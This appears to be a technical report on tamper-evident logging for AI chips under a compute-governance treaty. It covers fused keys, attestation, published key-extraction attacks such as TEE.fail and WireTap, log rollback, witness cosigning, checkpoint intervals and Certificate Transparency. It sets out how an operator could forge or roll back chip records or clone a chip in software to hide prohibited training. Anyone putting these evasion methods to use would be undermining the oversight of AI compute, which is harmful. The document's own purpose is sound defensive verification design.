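If an operator of AI chips is dishonest from the start and its own staff set up the logging, they can keep a copy of K₁ and compute every later key, even if the chip erases its own copies. They could also alter the logging software so that it never erases anything. In either case, a verifier would see a log with correct tags. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could record each other's latest hashes, so that one hijacked machine could not rewrite its history alone, but this doesn't help when one operator owns all the machines.

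An AI chip is more like the electronic wallet than the hacked server, because its operator, like the bank's customer, holds a device containing someone else's secrets. If the manufacturer creates the first key inside the chip and the operator needs six months to extract the current one, the operator cannot later rewrite the chip's first 26,280 records. But a verifier who discovers in December that the operator has a chip's key, and doesn't know when the operator obtained it, cannot tell from the tags which records came before the theft.

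## Keeping the signing key from the device's owner

The maker of an AI chip sells it with a secret signing key inside and has to keep the owner from learning that key. Makers of smart cards and games consoles face the same problem. How far a verifier can trust the chip's signed records depends on how the key gets into the chip and how hard it is for the owner to extract it.

### Fuses, fingerprints and certificates

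Many manufacturers burn the key into *fuses*, tiny links in the silicon that the factory sets permanently to 0 or 1. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a unique private key in the fuses of every H100. It says NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacturing. A verifier has to trust NVIDIA to have done this, because anyone with a surviving copy could sign as the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's undocumented security design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. They report that only a small security processor can read the fused key.

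A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) derives the key from manufacturing variation instead of storing it. When some kinds of memory power up, each cell settles on 0 or 1, and microscopic differences make most cells favour the same value every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, so a device can compute its own key from it at start-up and lose the key when the power goes off. But the pattern is noisy. If each of 256 cells had a 5 per cent chance of settling the other way, the chip would reproduce all 256 bits only about twice in a million starts. Designers therefore store error-correcting data beside the PUF, chosen so that it doesn't reveal the key. A PUF makes it harder to read a key out of a chip that is switched off, but a running chip still has to compute the key before it can sign anything, and an attacker can try to extract it then.

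Anyone can generate a key, so the manufacturer has to vouch for its chips' keys with a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a chip it made. The H100 uses a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the chip model, the department that issues identities, the individual chip and the key that signs the chip's reports.

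That last key, the *attestation key*, is separate from the fused one. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives it by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, then certifies it with the fused key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. When a verifier wants a report from the chip:

1. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.
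2. The chip puts that number into a report with 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with the attestation key.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, using its own copy of the root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has withdrawn any of them.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

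The H100 has no sealed log for this key to sign. A future chip could introduce its first logging key in the same way, by including its public half in an attestation report. Every record signed with that key or its successors would then trace back to the fused secret.

### What a stolen key is worth

With key erasure, an operator who extracts only the current logging key can forge only later records. An operator who extracts the fused key can certify a new "first" logging key and forge the chip's entire history since delivery, with valid signatures throughout. The forged history will not match any hashes that the verifier already holds, so the operator still cannot change the records those hashes cover without detection. A verifier who recorded each chip's first logging key at delivery would also notice the substitute.

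A stolen key also lets software imitate the chip. A program on an ordinary server can answer the verifier's challenges and write a plausible "idle" record every ten minutes while the real chip trains a model, disconnected from the logging system.

Hiding 5,000 chips of the example cluster this way takes 5,000 extractions if every chip has its own key, but only one if the whole product line shares a key. Stealing a shared key also discredits the records of every other owner. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger of sharing a key on Secret Network, a blockchain that encrypts its users' transactions with a master key shared by all its validating machines. Breaking into the protected area of one machine was enough to obtain the master key.

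Separate keys help only if the verifier links each one to a declared chip. If the verifier accepts any report with a valid certificate, a thief who steals one key from any machine can use it to sign reports for any number of machines.

### Keys that researchers have extracted

Most of the published evidence concerns *confidential computing*, a set of processor features that let a customer run work on someone else's server without the server's owner being able to read or change it. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's version, on the H100 and later chips, works only alongside one of the processor makers' versions. The technology is relevant here because, like a tamper-evident AI chip, it is meant to keep a secret from whoever owns the machine.

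In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) extracted the unique secret of AMD processors that contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores keys and can sign statements about the software a computer has started. In 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an Intel SGX attestation key with an attack called WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment for WireTap cost about $1,000, and the equipment for a related attack, Battering RAM, cost under $50. TEE.fail extended the work to current servers a few weeks after WireTap.

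Two more attacks followed in September 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a small circuit board and affects both Intel and AMD. The DDRop attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

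| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker got | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faulTPM (2023) | Two to three hours with the computer | About $200 | The processor's unique secret, which protects the TPM's keys | Not involved |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key | Not involved; the H100 doesn't use SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Passed, with a report from another computer |
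| Mior (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Forged AMD attestation reports | At risk through the host processor |
| DDRop (2026) | Physical access and control of the server | Low-cost circuit board | Forged Intel TDX attestation reports | At risk through the host processor |

Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for their TEE.fail attack from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier literature had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. The machine they attacked had Intel's highest trust rating, and with its key they could sign reports about machines that had no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest rating.

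None of these attacks extracted the key fused into an NVIDIA chip. TEE.fail still got past NVIDIA's attestation, because nothing in an H100's report ties it to the virtual machine that presents it (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). The researchers took a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere and presented it as their own, so they didn't need to own a GPU.

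It may be hard to stop a dishonest machine from borrowing another machine's genuine evidence. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented borrowing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A log is less exposed to this than a cloud customer is. A borrowed report identifies the chip that produced it, so a verifier who expects one signed record from each declared chip will notice if two records come from the same chip.

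The attacks also affect where a designer should put the logging key. In an ordinary server, the processor's memory is in slots that a technician can reach, but an H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues consider opening that package and probing the connections difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A log signed by the GPU with its own key should therefore be harder to forge than one signed by the host processor, though the only evidence for this is that nobody has published a successful attack.

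### What the makers promise

Intel said WireTap falls outside its *threat model*, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because the attacker has direct access to the hardware. It said the same about the later attack in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it had responded similarly to faulTPM. Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attack would make servers significantly more expensive to run. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of processors it has already sold, so an update won't help existing machines.

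NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Nertney lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. The basic attacks include those that use devices placed on the connections to a server's memory, which is where TEE.fail's equipment goes. But the white paper leaves the protection of that memory to the processor makers, who exclude attacks using such devices from their own promises. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, used together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

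These exclusions are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company guards the building and does not want to rob its customers. They leave out the case that matters to a verifier, where the building's owner is the suspect. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat this kind of hardware is supposed to address.

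The hardware can still deter an operator, mainly because a company risks being discovered. Equipment is no longer much of an obstacle, and neither is labour if the host processors sign the log. With eight GPUs per server, as in the machine Gu and colleagues tested, 5,000 chips fill 625 servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so one technician could attack every server in 156 hours, or about four working weeks. But the technicians would have to know what they were doing and why, and any of them might talk. A single device found in a server would also be hard to explain to a regulator or to the company's customers.

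That risk is smaller for a government, which can swear its technicians to secrecy and punish those who talk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries, and argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as in IAEA verification, rather than hardware that nobody can break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection against attackers potentially up to state level and lists it as an open research problem. Fused keys and attestation are probably good enough for a domestic regulator to make honest reporting the easier choice, but a treaty body should assume that the states it monitors can obtain the keys.

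### Renewing and revoking keys

If a firmware bug leaks an H100's attestation key but not its fused secret, NVIDIA can fix the bug. The new firmware has different measurements, so the chip will derive a new attestation key that the thief doesn't have. NVIDIA can then withdraw approval of the old firmware. The repair fails if the thief has the fused secret, because nobody can change that secret and the thief can use it to derive every future attestation key.

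A chip could also generate fresh random keys from time to time and have the manufacturer certify them. Renewing keys this way shuts out an intruder who broke in once and left. It does little against an operator, who is present for every renewal and, with the fused secret, can request one on the chip's behalf.

*Revocation* means the manufacturer withdraws a certificate so that verifiers stop accepting the key. NVIDIA runs an online service for checking whether a certificate has been revoked. A verifier on an isolated network can check certificates locally, but Nertney warns that the verifier's revocation data may be out of date. A greater weakness is that somebody has to know about the theft. An operator who has extracted a key from its own chip wants the key to stay valid, so it has no reason to report the theft.

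If researchers publish an attack that exploits a flaw in all 100,000 chips in the cluster, revoking every certificate would penalize an honest operator and leave the verifier with no signed log. Continuing to accept the certificates would mean relying on signatures that a dishonest operator could forge. A treaty would have to settle in advance what happens in that case and who decides, since the company that controls revocation may be based in a rival state.

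### One identity in two places

If a chip and its software clone both keep logging, the verifier will eventually receive two different records with the same number, both validly signed with the chip's key. This proves that somebody copied the key, or at least that the device signs more than it should. Checking for such duplicates works well against an operator who uses one chip's identity to disguise a second chip, or a thief who steals a key from another company, but not against an operator who owns both the chip and the clone and stops the original from sending records.

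The verifier can try to expose a clone that reports alone by asking for something that software can't easily fake. Monfared and colleagues tested puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, that a GPU solves much faster than an ordinary processor. If the verifier sends one to every declared chip at the same moment, each identity needs a suitable GPU behind it. But the operator can pause the hidden work, use the real chip to solve the puzzle, and then resume the work.

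Location checks have a similar weakness. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the request came from no more than 100 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used 169 measurement points on the internet to place a server with NVIDIA's B200 chips within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, and rejected all 11 decoy sites. This would expose a move to another country, but not a move to the next building. If the operator has extracted the key, a check on the signed reply locates the key rather than the chip. The paper's method also measures the GPU's own characteristics without relying on a vendor's key, which makes it more useful against clones than a signed reply alone.

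Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter remedy that some blockchain services are adopting, accepting only listed processors known to be in physically secure places. A verifier already has the list from the operator's declaration of its chips, but it lacks a place that is secure against the operator.

### Looking for traces

Physical inspection can help detect some of these attacks. Opening a chip's package is likely to damage it, and an inspector who compares the chip with photographs taken at delivery has a fair chance of noticing. TEE.fail is harder to detect. Goodin reports that the attacker needs to connect the equipment only once, and that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase. An inspector who arrives a month later will find an ordinary server, even though its key has been copied. To learn that someone had been inside, the inspector would need a seal on the server's case or memory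 slots, applied before the operator could use the attack equipment.

The equipment is also getting less conspicuous. Earlier devices for current memory were bulky and forced it to run more slowly, which a verifier could measure. De Meulemeester and colleagues' board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attack in *Mior* doesn't require opening the case, so a seal wouldn't detect it. Seals and inspections therefore have to be combined with prompt firmware updates. A verifier also has to decide how many chips to inspect and whether to require enclosures that erase their keys when opened.

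### A key that has to outlast its algorithm

An operator could also try to compute the private key from the public key, without tampering with the hardware. Signature algorithms are designed to make this infeasible, but a chip may stay in use for years after its designers choose the algorithm, and its records have to remain credible even longer.

The RSA signature algorithm is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. NIST, the US standards agency, disallowed 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013. A chip with a 1,024-bit key in its fuses could not have switched to a longer one.

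The H100's identity key uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which doesn't rely on factoring being hard, so faster factoring on ordinary computers doesn't threaten it. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both elliptic-curve and factoring-based keys. A manufacturer could then issue new certificates under a new root, and verifiers could install that root in their software, but the key fused into each chip would still be an elliptic-curve key. Any public key permanently built into a chip for checking firmware couldn't be replaced either. Someone who broke the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could write firmware that every chip of that model would accept, including firmware that logs whatever the operator wants.

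A signature scheme built only from hashes is the cautious choice for long-lived chips, because it adds no mathematical assumptions beyond those the log already makes about its hash function. NIST standardised one such scheme, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its private keys are small enough to fit in fuses, but even its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for signatures made with the H100's type of key. Signing all 14.4 million of the cluster's daily records with SLH-DSA would add 113 gigabytes a day to the 4 gigabytes it already logs.

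A chip could instead sign each record with an elliptic-curve key and sign only the last link of each day with SLH-DSA. That link depends on all the records before it, so one SLH-DSA signature covers the day's 144 records, and the whole cluster would need only 786 megabytes a day. If somebody broke elliptic curves in 2035, a verifier could still check which chip had signed the records of 2027, provided that nobody had extracted its SLH-DSA key in the meantime.

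## Fixing the log's latest state outside the owner's reach

In a *rollback*, an operator hides activity by restoring an old copy of the log. Suppose the operator copies a logging server's entire disk on Monday, including the current key, and trains a prohibited model from Tuesday to Thursday. On Friday it restores Monday's copy and fills the gap with false records of permitted work. Their tags are correct because the restored disk still holds the key that the server erased on Monday night. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because someone who can neither read nor change stored data can still put back an old copy (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024, *CRISP*). For example, a cloud company could look at a customer's files and then roll back the audit log to hide the access.

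A better log format can't reveal that Monday's copy is out of date, because that copy was once the complete, honest log and still passes every test an honest log must pass. As with a truncated log or a split view, the log itself contains no evidence of the change, so someone other than the owner has to know the log's latest length and root.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A *witness* is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint after confirming that it extends the last checkpoint the witness saw. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that readers reject any statement from an important internet authority unless a diverse group of witnesses has signed it. The paper's prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds.

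In the example cluster, the procedure would run every ten minutes:

1. Each chip signs its newest link. The operator's server combines the links into one new entry in the yearly tree and signs a checkpoint.
2. The server sends each witness the checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that witness signed, and a consistency proof connecting the two.
3. The witness checks the signature, compares the earlier size with its own notes, and verifies the proof.
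4. The witness saves the new checkpoint, then countersigns it and adds the time.
5. A reader accepts a record only if an inclusion proof connects it to a checkpoint with enough countersignatures.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for public logs. It requires the witness to compare sizes and save the result as a single operation. Otherwise, a witness handling two requests at once could sign the longer log, overwrite its saved record with the shorter one, and later sign a different continuation of the shorter log.

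If an operator restores Monday's copy, the log no longer extends the latest checkpoint. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for logs that stay with the organisation producing them, directs witnesses to refuse such a log and treat it as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. Under the draft, a witness run by the operator doesn't count, and records newer than the last witnessed checkpoint are no more trustworthy than an unwitnessed log.

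Running a witness takes few resources. The yearly tree has 52,560 entries, one per interval, so a consistency proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Witnesses never see the records, so they can't replace any that the operator destroys. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, therefore mentions a stricter kind of countersigner that also keeps and serves a full copy of the log.

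One honest witness is enough to stop the operator from rewriting what that witness has signed, but not to rule out a split view, where the operator shows different logs to different readers. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list, a forum for developers of a public log, wrote in 2022 that a countersignature shows only that nobody presented a split view to that witness. If two readers rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each reader and that reader's witnesses a separate log.

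The groups therefore have to overlap. If there are n witnesses and readers require q countersignatures, any two sets of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. An honest witness won't sign both branches, so a split view fails if fewer than 2q − n witnesses are dishonest. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, any two sets share at least three witnesses, so the system tolerates two dishonest ones. It also keeps working if two are offline, or if a rival state withholds its signature to embarrass the operator.

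This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices looked after by custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. For a treaty, the witnesses should belong to states that would not collude.

An operator could also show a reader an old checkpoint with genuine countersignatures and withhold newer checkpoints. The witness protocol lists this as an unsolved problem for monitors, the parties that read a log's contents. The chips' fixed schedule makes it easier to solve here, because a reader can reject any checkpoint whose countersignatures are more than, say, 20 minutes old.

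### Other places to keep the latest state

| Where | What it exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's server | Rollback and truncation | Others must trust the verifier's account of what it received |
| Several rival witnesses | Rollback, truncation and split views | Enough of them must stay online and independent |
| A public blockchain | Changes to a published checkpoint | The operator can publish two histories |
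| A counter inside the chip | Rollback and truncation | The operator holds the chip |

The simplest place to keep the log's latest state is the verifier's server. Koisser and Sadeghi's notary works this way, storing about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, which lets it locate tampering to within a second. Each example chip writes only 1.8 kilobytes of records an hour, so a verifier could store the records themselves in less space than the notary uses. If the operator won't hand over the records, the verifier can store their hashes instead, which take up 461 megabytes a day for the whole cluster. But a dishonest verifier could throw away a checkpoint and accuse the operator of never sending it, so the operator should insist on signed receipts. Two states that distrust each other will probably also want other witnesses.

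A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so neither the operator nor the verifier can remove an entry. Koisser and Sadeghi reject blockchains for device logs as too slow and expensive. The cost matters less here, because the cluster needs to publish only one hash per interval, and existing services combine many customers' hashes into a single Bitcoin transaction. The more serious problem is that a published hash proves only that a log existed by a certain time. An operator could publish hashes of two different logs and later reveal whichever looks better. Mih likewise distinguishes services that only time-stamp checkpoints from witnesses that check each checkpoint against the previous one.

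A treaty could require the operator to publish every checkpoint from one named account, where a second history would be visible. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes another approach, in which a blockchain is one of several witnesses and readers reject an entry if any witness reports a different root.

A *monotonic counter* is hardware that can count up but never down. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the device hashes its state together with the counter's value and signs the result. Anyone reading the state later compares that value with the counter. If the operator restores a copy made four days earlier, the log will be 576 records behind the counter. As with attestation, the verifier has to send a fresh random number with each request.

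Such counters wear out. Hartono and colleagues list a limit of 1.05 million increments for Intel's SGX and between 300,000 and 1.4 million for Trusted Platform Modules. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that SGX counters can fail within days, but that applies to storage systems that write constantly. A chip that increments its counter once every ten minutes would take 5.7 years to reach the lowest of these limits, 300,000.

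The availability of counters is a bigger obstacle. Intel's SGX development kit for Linux lacks the counter functions, according to the company's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. Sommer and colleagues found no local counter in the confidential virtual machines that cloud companies now offer, so their system keeps the count with an outside party.

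Counters can also make an honest operator look guilty. In Hartono and colleagues' system, if a crash occurs between saving new data and advancing the counter, the two no longer match and the program won't restart. Their design also assumes that nobody can tamper with the counter, which is a strong assumption when the chip is in the operator's building. An operator can also destroy the chip and its count together. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues let several processors keep counts for each other, but for AI chips those processors would have to belong to different parties.

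### Sites with no outside connection

Some data centres, especially military ones, have no link to the outside. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying AI training, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips at these sites store their hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to, for inspectors to read later. If inspectors came once a month, up to 72 million chip-hours of records would depend on the chips' own protections between visits.

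A site could instead send checkpoints out through a one-way link or by courier. Witnesses can publish their countersignatures outside, so the site doesn't need to receive anything back. Hashes and signatures look random and could therefore hide stolen data, which may concern a security officer, but checkpoints are too small to leak much. If 200-byte checkpoints consisted entirely of stolen data, 144 of them a day would carry only 29 kilobytes, and leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 95,000 years.

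Rival states could also place their own witness devices inside the site. The operator would then have physical access to the witnesses' keys, so these devices would need the same seals and inspections as the chips.

### How often to send a checkpoint

Until a checkpoint leaves the site, the operator can discard or replace the records it covers. The amount of computing at risk is the number of chips multiplied by the time between checkpoints. The table compares it with Shavit's estimates for training two older language models, which are 3,640 H100-days for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 29,600 for Google's PaLM. These estimates assume that every chip works at full speed, so real runs would take longer.

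| Interval | Chip-hours open to rewriting | H100-days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 16.8 million | 700,000 | 24 PaLM runs |
| One day | 2.4 million | 100,000 | 3.4 PaLM runs |
| One hour | 100,000 | 4,167 | 1.1 GPT-3 runs |
| Ten minutes | 16,667 | 694 | A fifth of a GPT-3 run |

The witnesses' response time adds a little to each figure. A delay of two seconds, as in Syta and colleagues' prototype, would add 56 chip-hours. Sending checkpoints more often than every ten minutes would not help unless the chips also wrote records more often.

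These figures don't limit how much an operator could falsify in a year, because a new window opens after every checkpoint and an operator who can forge a chip's records can do so in each window. Short intervals do leave less time to falsify records after learning what needs hiding. If managers learn at noon that a training run broke the rules, daily checkpoints may give them until midnight to change the records. With ten-minute checkpoints, they need to have planned the deception before the run began and to have false records ready for every interval.

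### When the records stop

An operator who can't rewrite the log can still stop sending records. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), a paper on rollback in cloud storage, detecting rollbacks turns them into denial-of-service attacks. The system never uses old data, but it may lose its data and stop working. Similarly, an operator can switch off a chip's logging and blame a fault.

Honest faults are common enough to make this believable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, which scales to about 47 a day on 100,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate from Meta's later work, one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. But the same paper's figure for a job on 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, would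 give 29 a day on 100,000 GPUs with eight per server. A verifier therefore can't predict the number of honest faults to within a factor of two.

The time lost is easier to bound. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of H100 and A100 servers in use, puts the average repair at 0.3 hours. If each of 80 daily faults stopped a server of eight chips from logging for that long, the cluster would lose 192 chip-hours of logging a day, as if eight of its 100,000 chips were permanently off. Many faults would stop logging for less time, since a software bug can stop a training job while the chip keeps logging. The same study counts every GPU error as an outage and estimates that servers are available 99.5 per cent of the time. That would be equivalent to 500 chips being off, which may overstate the logging time lost.

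The most lenient rule is a *grace period*, during which the verifier ignores a gap. Twenty minutes would cover the average repair. Operators would object that some faults take much longer, and Salpekar and colleagues describe investigations of corrupted calculations that lasted from several hours to several days. The rule is also easy to exploit, because a chip could repeatedly report once and then skip two records, sending no records two-thirds of the time without breaking the rule.

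A *cap on missing time* prevents that. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, says Google's Chrome team plans to look for 99 per cent uptime from organisations testing a new kind of certificate log, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month. The same allowance for each chip in the cluster would add up to 30,000 H100-days of missing time a month, enough to train PaLM. Under a cap of 0.1 per cent, it would take about ten months to accumulate that much, but the cap would still allow a dozen times the missing time that 80 faults a day would cause.

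The operator could reply that faults are not spread evenly over time. A one-hour building-wide power failure would exceed the monthly allowance of 0.1 per cent, so the rule would need an exception for outages that the verifier can confirm. Fault rates also change with the equipment. In Meta's clusters, failures of devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18 per cent between one version and the next.

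*Inspecting silent chips* uses the gaps to choose which chips to inspect. Suppose 47 faults silence 376 chips in a day, and the operator hides 1,000 more among them. Two silent chips picked at random would have a 93 per cent chance of including a hidden one. Reaching the same chance by picking from the whole cluster would take about 260 inspections.

Reaching the right chip proves nothing if the operator has already stopped the work and cleared the memory. An honest operator may also have nothing to show an inspector, because many faults disappear after a restart. Baker and colleagues propose external sensors that log the chips' power use, which would help both inspectors and honest operators. If the log shows that a chip drew full power for six hours, the chip was not broken. Operators will also object to strangers in their data centres. Shavit suggests removing the storage and taking the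 chips to a neutral site instead, though that puts them out of use for longer.

The strictest rule makes the chip halt until someone acknowledges its record. In Shavit's design, the chip signs a hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only after the server replies. A chip that stops sending hashes has therefore stopped computing, as long as the operator hasn't replaced its firmware.

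Operators have a strong objection to this rule, because large training runs usually need every chip to work in step. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting after a single failure takes up to ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which at their failure rate leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. The cluster's chips would need 14.4 million acknowledgements a day. If one in a million went missing and each loss forced a restart, the operator would lose another 2.4 hours a day. Resending lost messages would avoid most of these restarts, and Meta's newer method, which restarts only the affected group of chips, shortens the stall to three minutes.

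A chip could also keep working and recording for, say, six hours without an acknowledgement before halting. A cut cable would then not interrupt the operator's work at first, and the verifier would still get the records once the connection returned. However, up to 600,000 chip-hours of records would have no outside protection in the meantime.

The other objection is that the rule lets the verifier shut down the operator's data centre, a power no state is likely to give a rival. If the chips instead accepted a checkpoint countersigned by any five of the seven witnesses, the cluster would stop only if at least three witnesses refused to sign.

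## How Certificate Transparency works and where it has failed

Web browsers already enforce a rule similar to halting a chip until someone acknowledges its record. Under a system called *Certificate Transparency*, Google's Chrome rejects a website's certificate unless at least two public logs have acknowledged it. Cloudflare (2025), an internet company that runs some of the logs, put the total logged since 2013 at more than 17 billion certificates.

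### The break-in at DigiNotar

A website's *certificate* tells a browser which public key belongs to that site. Without one, someone who controls the network between a customer and a bank could pose as the bank. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that browser makers trust, checks that an applicant controls the site's name and then signs the certificate. Cloudflare compares this system to a castle with 150 doors, because any authority can issue a certificate for any site.

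In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attackers used one of these, which covered Google's addresses, to impersonate Gmail to selected users in Iran. The certificate's signature was genuine, so an ordinary browser check would have accepted it. Google noticed because it used *pinning*, in which a browser accepts only certain keys for a given site. Keeping a list of accepted keys for every site on the web would be impractical.

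A team at Google designed Certificate Transparency in response, and the IETF published the design in June 2013 as RFC 6962. It puts certificates where the domain's owner can find them, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad one.

### The route of one certificate

Suppose a bakery wants a certificate for bakery.example.

1. The bakery applies to an authority such as Let's Encrypt, which checks that the bakery controls the name.
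2. The authority signs a *precertificate*, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log's server checks that a recognised authority signed the precertificate, then returns a *signed certificate timestamp*. This is a promise to add the entry within a set delay, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bakery.
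5. Each log's server adds the entry to a Merkle tree and publishes a new checkpoint.
6. A customer's browser checks the signatures of the authority and the logs, and shows an error if there are too few valid timestamps.
7. A monitor downloads the new entries, checks them against the checkpoint, and warns the bakery about any certificate for its name that it didn't request.

The bakery wants customers to reach its site, not an impostor's. The authority logs the certificate so that its customers don't get one that browsers reject. Browser makers want to protect their users but can't watch every authority, and public logs let outsiders help watch them. Some monitors charge site owners for alerts.

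The organisations that run the logs have a weaker motive, since the work is expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at nearly seven figures. In April 2025 Cloudflare counted only six organisations running logs, including itself. By October, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) listed eight. Several of them also issue certificates, and Google makes the most widely used browser, so these operators have a stake in keeping the system going.

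### How browsers made logging compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages. In 2015 it covered only a premium type of certificate. In June 2016 Chrome extended it to all new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to the US government's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome began enforcing the rule in July 2018 for all public certificates issued after 30 April that year. Firefox did not follow on desktop computers until February 2025.

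Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must belong to different organisations. When the timestamps are inside the certificate, as they usually are, at least one must come from a log that Chrome still approves when the user visits the site. An unlogged certificate doesn't work in Chrome, but the policy doesn't treat it as a breach of the rules, so nobody has to investigate or punish the authority that issued it.

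Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has since added a direct requirement that authorities log every precertificate before they issue the corresponding certificate, starting on 15 June 2026. DigiCert (2026), a large authority, announced that from 1 June it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates.

Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it has been unable to update its list of approved logs for 70 days. Without this exception, an old copy of the browser would reject good certificates that use newer logs. But people who don't update their browsers lose the protection.

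### Guarantees and promises

| What a site owner would like to know | What supports it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered or removed an entry since an earlier checkpoint | Cryptography | A consistency proof fails |
| The log's key signed this timestamp | Cryptography | The signature is invalid |
| The certificate will appear in the log within 24 hours | The log keeper's promise | Somebody who has the timestamp looks for the entry |
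| Everyone sees the same log | The log keeper's promise | Readers compare checkpoints |
| The authority was right to issue the certificate | The authority's word | The site's owner finds the certificate in the log |

The designers settled for a promise in the third row because waiting for each log to update would have slowed down the issuing of certificates. An attacker who controlled an authority and two logs run by different organisations could therefore make a certificate that had valid timestamps but never appeared in public. Anyone who had the timestamps and checked the logs could later prove that the logs had broken their promise, but for years Chrome didn't make this check. Stark and Thompson (2020) acknowledged in *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, a Chrome design document, that the browser verified the signature on each timestamp but not whether the certificate was in the log. Chrome did require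 one of the timestamps to come from a log run by Google, but it dropped this rule for certificates issued from April 2022, according to the security company Hardenize.

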